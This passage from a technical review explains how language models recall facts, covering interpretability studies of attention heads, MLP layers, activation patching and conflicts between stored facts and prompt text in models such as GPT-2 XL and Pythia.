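The model's output reflects both the subject and the relation. For the Colosseum's country, the top three tokens were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania matches only the relation, since it is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome matches only the subject, since it is connected to the Colosseum but is a city.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. These figures leave out several components that lower the score. They also count only what each component writes directly into the prediction at the final position, so they exclude the early MLP layers that look up facts at the subject, even though the subject heads depend on what those layers retrieve.

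### Why a subject swap misses the relation's part

The contributions add together. Suppose "The Colosseum" adds 3 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome", while "is in the country of" adds 2 to the scores of both "Italy" and "France". "The Eiffel Tower" would instead add 3 to both "France" and "Paris".

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | France | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
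| "is in the country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total for the Colosseum** | **5** | **3** | **2** | **0** |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "is in the country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total for the Eiffel Tower** | **2** | **0** | **5** | **3** |

Italy has the highest score on the first prompt, 5. The subject's contribution alone would leave it tied for first with Rome, and the relation's contribution alone would leave it tied for first with France.

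The logit difference between "Italy" and "France" is 5 − 2 = 3 in the Colosseum prompt and 2 − 5 = −3 in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Patching the subject's contribution from the first run into the second raises the difference from −3 to 3, a normalised effect of 1. Patching the relation's contribution has no effect because it is the same in both runs. Even without patching, it cancels out of the logit difference because it adds 2 to both answers. An experimenter using this subject swap would conclude that the relation's components do nothing.

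Swapping the relation reveals its contributions. The subject adds 3 to both "Italy" and "Rome", so its contribution now cancels out. If "is in the city of" adds 2 to both "Rome" and "Paris", then "Rome" scores 5 and "Italy" scores 3 in the new Colosseum prompt. Patching in the relation's contribution from the country prompt reverses the result.

Subject swaps miss a large part of how Pythia 2.8B recalls facts. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each group of components in turn and measured the increase in loss (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability). The table gives the percentage increase for three relations.

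| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| "plays the sport of" | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |

For countries, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct country fell from about 60 per cent to under 2 per cent. Yet when the researchers patched the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts with different subjects, the average probability of the correct country did not fall, and the logit difference fell only slightly. Swapping subjects therefore barely detected the heads that mattered most for the answer.

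The *Fact Finding* experiments have the same limitation. They swapped athletes and compared the scores of two sports, so the heads they identified explain why the model prefers basketball to baseball for Tim Duncan, but not why it names a sport at all. The Google DeepMind team suspected that its example sentence about golf raised the scores of all sports, because without that sentence the model gave considerable probability to "his" or "her".

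The two studies of Pythia 2.8B give consistent accounts of what the subject contributes. Head 20 in layer 16, which *Fact Finding* identified as the main reader of an athlete's sport, is also a subject head for sports in the additive account. Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent, but they used different prompts and methods.

The separation between head types is less clear in a larger model. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation's tokens but favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head produced much the same list of sports for every player. Facts about the player had therefore already moved to the relation's tokens. Blocking attention to the final position cannot rule out this leakage.

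### Moving a request between prompts

Patching can also test what the final position has received before it extracts an answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) used prompts that separate a request from the information needed to answer it. A typical prompt contains a short story about a veterinarian named Christopher, set in Valencia, followed by a question about which city the story is set in. They copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another with a different story and question.

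In Pythia 2.8B, patches before layer 13 left the second prompt's answer unchanged. Patches after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer, as expected so close to the output. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. For example, if the first prompt asked for the city and the second asked for the main character's name, the model gave the city from the second story, which was correct for neither original prompt. Its accuracy on this combined task matched its normal accuracy. By these layers, the final position held the request in a form that later layers could apply to another story, but it didn't yet hold the answer.

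Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching and tested it on 18 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. They examined 106 pairs of model and task in which the model was more than 70 per cent accurate. In 98 of them, the combined answer got at least 70 per cent of the probability the model normally gave correct answers. The patch also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after, so the activation encodes the meaning of the request, not just its wording or position.

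Most of these tasks require the model to find information in the prompt, and only one of the six domains is factual recall. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how models handle requests in general than of how they retrieve facts from their weights. Individual components also behaved less uniformly than layers. In a detailed study of Pythia 2.8B, some heads contributed to the answer only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco.

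Request-patching applied to facts would mean copying the final position's state from "The Louvre is in the country of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of" and getting "Italy". Both accounts of recall predict this result. If the relation acts as a query, the patched state retrieves the country from the Colosseum's representation. If the subject's and relation's contributions add up, the patched state has already raised the scores of countries, and subject heads in later layers then add to both "Italy" and "Rome". Request-patching supports the claim that the relation arrives separately from the subject, but it can't show how the two combine.

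### Facts that change with the year

Some prompts need a third piece of information, such as a year, in addition to the subject and the relation. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct completions, but "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should give "Real Madrid", and the same prompt with 2020 should give "Juventus". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied such prompts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The contrast prompts in each pair differed only in the year, and the study kept a pair only if the model answered both prompts correctly.

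Niwa and colleagues first blocked attention to the year. Blocking attention from the subject's tokens to the year in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. Blocking it from the final position had an effect from the middle layers onwards, and blocking it from the relation's tokens had little effect. The year therefore affects the answer through two routes, which they call subject-mediated and direct.

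If the year acts through the subject-mediated route, it changes the representation of the subject, so patching the last subject token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt would raise the score of "Real Madrid" and lower that of "Juventus". This pattern appeared in all four models, while the average score of answers for other years changed little. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The models had therefore combined the year with the particular person before the relation appeared in the prompt.

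On the direct route, the final position receives information directly from the year. When the researchers added only this signal from one prompt to the run on the other, they recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the logit difference. When they also held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed, they recovered at most 1 per cent. On this route, MLP layers at the final position turn a year into a preference for one answer, a more specific role than the general boost to countries or sports that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

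To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues let only the subject, only the final position, both or neither read the year. They measured the score of the correct answer minus that of an answer for another year, and calculated the gain over the run in which neither could read it. If the routes work independently, the gains should satisfy

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} = G_{\text{both}}$$

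The sum of the two routes' separate gains was within 5 per cent of their joint gain in three models and 7 per cent below it in the fourth. Together, the routes accounted for 69 to 90 per cent of the year's full effect. The rest required information about the year to reach other token positions. The subject route's share of the two gains varied by relation, from 64 to 75 per cent for political positions to 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams.

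### Facts that need two steps

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" includes neither "Texas" nor "Austin". A model could complete it with "Austin" by first retrieving "Texas" and then using it as the subject of a second fact. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Anthropic tested this on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). The researchers described the model's activations in terms of features, which are patterns that can be labeled by the texts in which they occur. They found features for Texas and others for naming a capital between the input and the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

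The swap changes the intermediate subject, the state, but keeps the relation, just as replacing the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower does in a one-step prompt. Its success shows that later parts of the model can use the state to determine the capital. But the analysis also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step only partly explains the original answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues likewise report in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that models sometimes take shortcuts on reasoning questions instead of recalling the facts needed for each step.

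Chughtai and colleagues suggest that addition might explain some two-step answers without an explicit sequence of lookups. In the Dallas prompt, for example, "Dallas" could raise the scores of places in Texas while "capital" raises the scores of capitals, giving "Austin" the highest total. The California swap is evidence that addition is not the complete explanation, because the answer changed with the state even though the words "Dallas" and "capital" stayed in the prompt.

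### Does the relation select or add?

In the three-step account, the relation controls what the attention heads extract from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found this mechanism relatively unimportant. Some heads attended more to the subject when the relation matched the kind of fact they extract, but the researchers found only a handful of clear cases, all related to countries. Most subject heads extracted their usual facts whatever the relation.

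In all four models in the experiments with years, changing the relation affected which heads read the subject much more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of heads whose attention to the last subject token was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what these heads carried from that token to the final position. This changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67 per cent of prompts, compared with 8 to 12 per cent when they did the same to other heads with contributions of similar size.

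This shows that the answer depends on information carried by relation-sensitive heads. But the intervention removed everything these heads read from the subject, so it doesn't show that their sensitivity to the relation produces the right answer. A more direct test would leave the subject's information in place and replace only the heads' attention weights with those from a prompt about a different relation. If the relation acts as a query, the model should then tend to give the answer for that other relation.

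Differences in models and prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. Niwa and colleagues used newer and larger models, five example sentences before each question, and subjects with several possible answers. A subject head that always extracts a person's team is enough when there is only one team. More selective heads may be needed when the answer depends on the year and on whether the question is about a team or a political office. The two mechanisms can coexist, since a head can extract a fact selectively and add its output to a score that other heads have already raised.

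Niwa found that the two routes for the year add up, but this does not settle the matter in favour of the additive account. On each route, the model may still combine the year with the subject or the relation in a way that is not a simple sum.

### Does word order matter?

If the relation comes first, as in "The country that contains the Colosseum is", the last subject token can attend to it, so the model could retrieve Italy without also retrieving the Colosseum's city and age.

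Geva and colleagues divided their prompts by whether the subject came first. Subject information reached the final position at the same range of layers in both groups. When part of the relation came first, blocking the final position's attention to the relation hurt predictions more, and did so across more layers. They attribute this difference to the models' general dependence on the first token. But they blocked only the final position's attention to earlier tokens, so the comparison could not detect whether the relation had already changed what the model retrieved at the subject.

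The *Fact Finding* results suggest that earlier context can have little influence on the subject's representation. The sport was almost as easy to read from the last name token when the model received only the athlete's name as when the sentence about Tiger Woods and golf came first. However, most athletes have only one sport to retrieve. When a year given earlier in the prompt determined which of several answers was correct, it did change the subject's representation. Word order therefore affects which mechanisms are available, even if the subject's information moves to the final position at the same layers.

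For the same reason, the subject-mediated route can exist only if the year comes before the subject. Niwa and colleagues did not test the opposite order. In English, putting the year after the subject while keeping the answer at the end changes the construction or produces an unusual sentence, so any difference in the results might come from the wording rather than the order. They propose repeating the experiment in a language where both orders are natural.

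## Does a correct answer come from memory, from surface cues or from the prompt itself?

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling a stored fact or relying on Lindgren's Swedish-sounding name. Experimenters usually select facts by checking that the model's answer is correct, which doesn't separate the two cases. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) sorted predictions by their likely source and found that the peak in the middle MLP layers seen in the original traces appears clearly only when the model recalls a stored fact.

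The prompt can also supply an answer. Given "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", a model can repeat "London" without recalling anything about Poland. Several studies use such prompts to look for the parts of a model that make it answer from memory rather than from the prompt, but these may not be the parts that retrieve the fact.

### How PRISM sorts predictions

Saynova and colleagues' method, PRISM, first checks that the prediction is of a valid type, such as a place name after "was born in". The model then completes several paraphrases of the same incomplete fact. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the three most probable tokens for at least five paraphrases, and unconfident if it is among them for only one.

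Confidence alone doesn't indicate memory, because a Swedish-sounding name suggests Sweden however the prompt is worded. PRISM therefore looks for three kinds of cue:

- **Names.** The model completes "[name] is a common name in the following country:", or the same sentence about a city. If the original prediction is among the ten most probable tokens, the name may have suggested it.
- **Wording.** A word such as "she" or "it" replaces the subject. If the original prediction is still among the top ten, the rest of the prompt may have been enough.
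- **Overlap.** The prediction repeats part of the subject's name, as when a model names "Lim" as the country whose capital is the invented city of Limanaga.

The method also uses how many views the subject's Wikipedia page received in 2019, because earlier research found that models are more likely to have learned facts about popular subjects. Saynova and colleagues treat facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 views as unlikely to have been memorised.

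These tests define four classes. The table shows how the researchers collected each class for GPT-2 XL.

| Class | Source of the prompts | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of other" → "clubs" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real subjects with few page views; unconfident predictions | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) | 3,282 |
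| Heuristics | Invented subjects; confident predictions with one kind of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Real subjects with many page views; confident, correct predictions without a detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

PRISM is designed to collect clean examples of each class and leaves many facts unclassified. The fact about Lindgren is probably one of them. A model is likely to list Sweden among the countries where her name is common, which would exclude her from the exact recall class, and the heuristics class contains only invented subjects. The method therefore can't show what happens when a model knows a fact and the name also suggests it.

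### Surface cues in CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set used in many studies of factual recall. Their filters marked 510 items as likely to rest on cues: 335 for their wording, 155 for a person's name and 20 for both. The subject had low popularity in 365 items, including 172 of the 510. About 478 items (40 per cent) had a popular subject and no detected cue.

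Some wording cues arose because GPT-2 XL had continued the templates before reaching the answer. In one prompt, an athlete "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leaves few plausible answers besides "hockey". In another, the language used by Louis Bonaparte "is not the language of the", and the expected answer is "French". Eight items contain such a "not", so for these the dataset counts a completion as correct when it states the opposite of the fact.

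Adding noise to the subject identifies some of these prompts. The noise made the original answer more likely in 22 of the 1,209 items, 18 of which the wording filter had marked. In another 37, it lowered the answer's probability by less than 40 per cent. An experimenter can run this check before patching and discard prompts whose answers hardly depend on the subject.

The name filter is weaker evidence that the model relied on a cue. It marked 175 of the 205 items about people that it could test, which is 85 per cent (the paper gives 92.5 per cent). Because it accepts any of ten tokens, it can flag countries that the model links only loosely to a name. A model may also associate "Giuseppe Angeli" with Italy partly because it has stored information about him. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters show only that the model could have used a cue.

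### The peak belongs mainly to exact recall

The researchers traced 1,000 prompts from each class with noise added to the subject, and divided each gain in probability by the probability lost to noise. In the final version of the paper, they also repeated the Geva team's experiments, blocking attention from the final position to either the subject or the other tokens. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, with losses as percentages of the prediction's probability.

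| Class | Strongest effects in tracing | Loss without the subject | Loss without the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Final position, late layers | 7 | 50 |
| Guesswork | Final position, late layers | 40 | 50 |
| Heuristics | No position stands out | Little or none | 20 |
| Exact recall | Last subject token, middle MLP layers | 80 | 15 to 45 |

The result for exact recall supports the hypothesis of Meng's team. If the peak reflected how GPT-2 XL processes the end of any name, it should appear just as clearly for invented people or in ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Tracing the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models supports the same conclusions.

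Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses. The familiar peak at the last subject token reappeared, although two thirds of the prompts came from classes that do not clearly show it. In an invented example of how this can happen, restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 45 per cent of the lost probability for remembered facts and 12 per cent for the rest. The mixture then averages about 23 per cent, which stands out if no other position exceeds 15 per cent.

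Meng's team didn't divide by the lost probability, which can make remembered facts dominate the average even more, because the model tends to be more confident about them and so has more probability to recover. The mixture shows that an average trace can't establish how the model produces most of the answers in a sample. It doesn't prove that the original sample was composed this way, and Saynova and colleagues don't claim that it does.

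### How clean are the classes?

The filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects where the filters detected no cue. The model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" to anthropology, probably because real scholars have those surnames. In 938 of these predictions, it named the country or region of an invented capital city, and the name filter covers only people. Saynova and colleagues removed these cases from the heuristics class, but similar cues could go undetected among the exact recall cases.

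A subject's popularity reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because page views measure interest in the subject, not the model's knowledge of a particular fact. A model could recognise a well-known musician and still guess where she was born.

The classes differ in their subjects as well as in the source of the answer. Exact recall uses real, popular subjects, while the heuristics class uses names that the model has probably never encountered. The main traces used the most probable predictions in each class. When Saynova and colleagues traced the least probable ones instead, the final position had larger effects, so part of the contrast between classes may come from differences in the model's confidence. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall prompts paraphrase only 191 facts, so 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 independent examples. Each Llama dataset contains about 600 such facts.

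Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used only causal tracing in the preprint. They warned that they couldn't tell whether the classes involve different computations or the tracing method responds differently to different data. The final version's attention experiments reduce this concern because they separate the classes without adding noise or restoring activations. Neither version tests the classes with subject swaps.

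When an invented person's name suggests the answer, blocking the final position from reading the name should lower the answer's probability substantially, but in the attention experiments it fell only slightly. Information about the name may already have leaked into the relation's tokens, which Geva's method cannot rule out. Saynova and colleagues leave the small effect for further analysis.

They also trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's class from its tracing results. It classified 73 per cent of held-out GPT-2 XL prompts correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. It misclassified 52 of the 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics, so tracing cannot yet reliably identify the source of a single answer. The 73 per cent figure may overstate its accuracy if paraphrases of the same fact appeared in both the training and test data.

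### Subject swaps can carry the same confound

Swapping subjects does not remove the cues in their names. Suppose an experimenter replaces Astrid Lindgren with the Italian writer Umberto Eco. Restoring the last subject token's activation from the Lindgren prompt could bring back "Sweden" because the activation encodes her birthplace, or only because it encodes a Swedish-sounding name. The two prompts meet all the usual rules for building pairs, but they differ in both the subject's birthplace and the name's apparent origin, so the patch could succeed for either reason.

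A prompt about a product can contain its own answer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact by topic. More than half concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". In GPT-2 small, the logit lens found the correct answer at the subject's position for these topics, but not for arts and entertainment, where the prompts tend to ask about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's language. Much of what looked like stored knowledge at the subject's position may therefore have come from the company's name in the prompt.

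Saynova and colleagues found no such overlap in their 1,209 items, so the problem depends on which part of CounterFact an experimenter uses. It is also less likely to affect the sports facts in Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* posts, since little in the name "Tim Duncan" suggests basketball.

Swapping invented names could measure how much surface cues affect the answer without memory. For example, an experimenter could swap "Hirashima Hideyoshi" with "Ha Songmin", an invented name that leads Llama 2 7B to predict South Korea. If patching between these names has about the same effect at the same layers as patching between real people from Japan and South Korea, those layers may only be processing the origin of names. If patching between real people has a much larger effect in the middle layers, memory is a better explanation for the difference. The invented names must not resemble those of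 famous people, to avoid the Schopenhauer problem.

Pairs of names with the same origin test memory more strictly. Tove Jansson, who created the Moomins, was born in Helsinki and has a name as Swedish as Lindgren's. If patching between these two writers changes the answer from "Sweden" to "Finland", a general association between Swedish names and Sweden could hardly explain the change. The footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović was born in Malmö but doesn't have a typically Swedish name, so a model that answers "Sweden" for him gets little help from it. However, the model must know both people in a pair, so the test is limited to famous exceptions.

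### When the prompt gives the wrong answer

A surface cue still relies on an association learned in training, whereas a false statement in the prompt gives the model an answer to copy. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied how models resolve a conflict between such a statement and a fact learned in training. For instance, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for Poland's capital. They paired every country with every wrong capital, producing 62,992 prompts, and recorded which city appeared in the model's full reply.

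Whether a model answered from memory or from the prompt depended on how often the names occurred in training. Yu's team could count them for the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The more often a country appeared, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt if its name was common, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, answered from memory more often, and this tendency emerged first for frequently mentioned countries.

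Frequency is therefore another variable to control in a contrast pair. If one country is much more common in the training text than the other, a patch may change both which capital the model recalls and how strongly that memory influences the answer.

Yu and colleagues looked for the responsible components by measuring how much each attention head in Pythia-1.4b directly promoted the real capital over the false one. They selected one "memory head", number 7 in layer 15, and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7. The share of replies with the false capital rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent (88 per cent in the paper's abstract), while the share with the real capital fell from 43 to 4 per cent.

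A negative multiplier reverses the head's output instead of just switching it off, so a head that normally raises the score of "Warsaw" now lowers it. Reversing the output shows that the head can strongly influence the reply, but it exaggerates how much the head normally contributes. Strengthening the same head was much less effective, increasing the share of real capitals only to about 50 per cent.

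The intervention also raised the number of replies that began by restating the sentence "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92 per cent of the latter continued with the false capital. Before the intervention, many replies named neither city, often repeating the country's name instead. Replies with the real capital fell by 39 percentage points and those with the false one rose by 60, so if few replies named both, about 21 points of the rise must have come from replies that had named neither. Yu and colleagues suggest that reversing the head made the model pay more attention to the prompt and copy from it, but they did not test this.

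The head's weights promote words related to places, which suggests that it specialises in geography rather than promoting true answers in general. Applying the same scaling on CounterFact reduced the shares of both real and false answers and increased the share of invalid ones. Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on the capitals, but its weights were harder to interpret. The 88 per cent result therefore shows that a single head can be enough to control the answer on one task, but not that only this head can do so.

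### Favouring a fact without retrieving it

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that make a false statement and then repeat it with the answer left off, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases.

Two attention heads accounted for about 70 per cent of all attention-head contributions in favour of the true answer, "Apple", over the false one, "Google". Both shifted the logit difference towards "Apple" by attending mainly to "Google" and lowering its score. Neither head retrieved "Apple", which they supported less than the average head in their layers did.

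When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. Scaling three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. The factual score can improve after such an intervention because the model copies less, even if it recalls no more than before.

Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts without the false statement. After filtering the data again, they reproduced the main findings. They then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time with this wording, compared with 5 per cent for the original wording on a somewhat different set of facts. The original design had made copying unusually easy, because the model only had to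 complete a sentence that was already in the prompt.

Scaling the two heads on these 4,329 questions gave the following results.

| GPT-2 small's answer | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False, from the prompt | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The false answer disappeared from nearly 2,000 replies, but the true answer appeared in only 593 more. In the other 1,403 cases, the model gave some other word. If the heads had been retrieving the fact, strengthening them should have produced many more true answers, so the results fit suppression much better than retrieval.

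The effect of the two heads also depends on the topic and the model. In GPT-2 small, scaling them made the true answer more common than the false one only for vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. The first two are the topics where product names tend to contain the company's name. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers from 15 per cent to at most 22 per cent. Either the larger model spreads this work over more components, or the logit lens failed to find the components responsible.

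One head in GPT-2 small seems to support either the correct or the false answer, depending on the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* finds that head 0 in layer 10 strongly supports the false answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that the same head helps the model produce the correct capital when the prompt contains no false statement. It describes this head as an amplifier of whichever answer the model already favours, and head 8 in layer 9 as able to map countries to capitals by itself. An amplifier would support "Warsaw" in an ordinary prompt and "London" once copying has put "London" ahead, so calling it a fact head or a copying head would be misleading.

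### What a conflicting prompt can locate

A conflict prompt requires the model to find an answer in the text, possibly recall another, and choose one. A component that changes the outcome could be involved in any of these steps. Suppose recall adds 4 to the score of "Warsaw" and copying adds 6 to the score of "London", so "London" wins. An attention head that subtracts 5 from "London" makes "Warsaw" win, although recall still adds only 4. The logit difference rises from −2 to +3, just as it would if another component had added 5 to "Warsaw", so we can distinguish the two cases only by looking at each score separately.

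Carefully chosen contrast prompts can isolate the steps better than a single conflict prompt. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an instruction about whether to use the false statement, then made pairs of prompts by varying one part at a time. In the first prompt of each pair, they state that the capital of France is London and ask for the capital of France.

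| What changes | Example | Correct answers | What the contrast targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | Paris or London | The choice between memory and the text |
| The country in the question | France or Italy, with the context ignored | Paris or Rome | The remembered answer |
| The city in the false statement | London or Rome, with the context followed | London or Rome | The copied answer |

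In the instruction row, recall of Paris may be the same in both runs, so patching would not detect it. The country row comes closest to an ordinary subject swap. But the false statement is still about France when the question is about Italy, so the two prompts also differ in whether they contradict memory. Changing the country in both the statement and the question would keep the conflict and leave "London" as the answer to copy.

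Minder and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 to follow instructions to answer either from the text in the prompt or from memory. The trained models did so with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controlled which source the model used. The same direction also worked in related models without this training, even when the prompt contained no instruction.

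This direction is strong evidence for a place where models settle the conflict between sources. One number along a single direction cannot specify the answers to many different questions, so it can only affect which source the model uses, and the model must retrieve the facts elsewhere. The search that led to the layer also covered only attention outputs at the final position, so it could not have found MLP layers that retrieve "Paris" at the subject.

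Unlike the traces of factual recall, the results on contradictory prompts therefore show how a model may override a fact it could otherwise produce. A component that matters for overriding a fact need not be active when the prompt contains nothing to copy. To count it as part of recall, an experimenter would have to show that it also matters for the plain prompt "The capital of Poland is".

Two associations learned in training can also conflict without either answer appearing in the prompt. Ibrahimović's name may suggest a country in the Balkans, while the model has stored the fact that he was born in Sweden. Patching activations between a prompt about him and one about someone with a similar name who was born in the Balkans would change the stored fact while keeping the name cue roughly fixed. Since the prompt contains no false statement to copy, heads that suppress copied words should matter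 much less, and any that still had a large effect would need another explanation.

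## Can a patch change the answer without revealing the mechanism?

Yes, and a patch can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the replaced component. In the earlier Pythia-1.4b experiment, reversing one attention head's output made the model repeat false capitals, which showed that a large effect can exaggerate a component's normal role. Careful contrast prompts don't prevent these errors, which come from how components depend on each other and from which part of an activation the experimenter copies.

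### When two components share the work

In the thought experiment by Heimersheim and Nanda, component C reads from components A and B, and only C connects to the output. C may need the right input from both or from just one. The table covers both cases and includes patching A and B at the same time.

| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A | Answer stays wrong | Answer returns |
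| Restore A and B | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Restore C | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Disrupt A | Answer breaks | Answer survives |
| Disrupt A and B | Answer breaks | Answer breaks |
| Disrupt C | Answer breaks | Answer breaks |

A model often needs every token of a name to recall a fact, so restoring only one may not bring back the answer. Suppose an experimenter swaps Tim Duncan for George Brett. Restoring only the first token gives the model "Tim Brett", and restoring only the last gives it "George Duncan". Neither name identifies a basketball player, so neither patch brings back "basketball".

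When a stored fact and a surface cue support the same answer, a patch that removes only the stored fact leaves the cue in place. The model could then still give the same answer, and the stored fact would appear to play no part.

Patching in both directions distinguishes these two cases, but it can still miss a component in a slightly larger circuit. Suppose C needs either A or B, and also needs a fourth component, D. Restoring A has no effect because D still has its value from the contrast run, and disrupting A has no effect because B still works. A narrow contrast helps here. If D carries the relation and the prompts differ only in their subject, D has the right value in both runs, so restoring A is enough to restore C.

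When an experimenter has to patch several components at once, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so there are 719,400 pairs to test at a single token position.

### What a late patch brings with it

When a patch restores a late layer's output from a clean run, that output already reflects the clean computation in every earlier layer. In GPT-2 XL, for example, restoring late attention layers at the final position recovered much of the probability lost to noise, even though the subject's activations remained noised. In the clean run, those attention layers had attended to a clean subject. The patch therefore bypasses any lookup at the subject's position and cannot show whether the model depends on it.

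Path patching provides more detail because it changes what only one later component receives, whereas an ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. Heimersheim and Nanda apply it to their imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring the answer back. When disrupting a clean run, the experimenter must leave three connections clean to preserve the answer, because the one from the head to the neuron also matters. Contrast prompts that replace only "Nobel" or only "Peace" would also show which component depends on which word.

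Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. An attention head may affect the answer only through a later MLP layer, or it may affect the answer directly while the MLP layer strengthens or weakens its signal.

### Components that compensate

In the two-component example, the backup is always present. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that later layers change what they do after an intervention. The team studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final position with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements each time.

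Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer and lets all later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disturb later layers.

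Two reactions explain the difference. When the team replaced attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer's score. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less when an attention layer no longer raised it. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Compensation by later layers can reverse a ranking of layers by importance. In an invented example, layer P adds 2 logits to the correct answer and layer Q adds 1. If later layers make up for 70 per cent of P's lost contribution and none of Q's, disrupting P lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.6 and disrupting Q lowers it by 1. Q looks more important, although P contributes twice as much in the undisturbed model.

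Later layers compensated more when the disrupted layer had a larger direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the size of that effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' response. But the compensation was incomplete at every layer past 13, so disrupting an important layer still had some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since even 30 per cent of a large contribution is usually visible.

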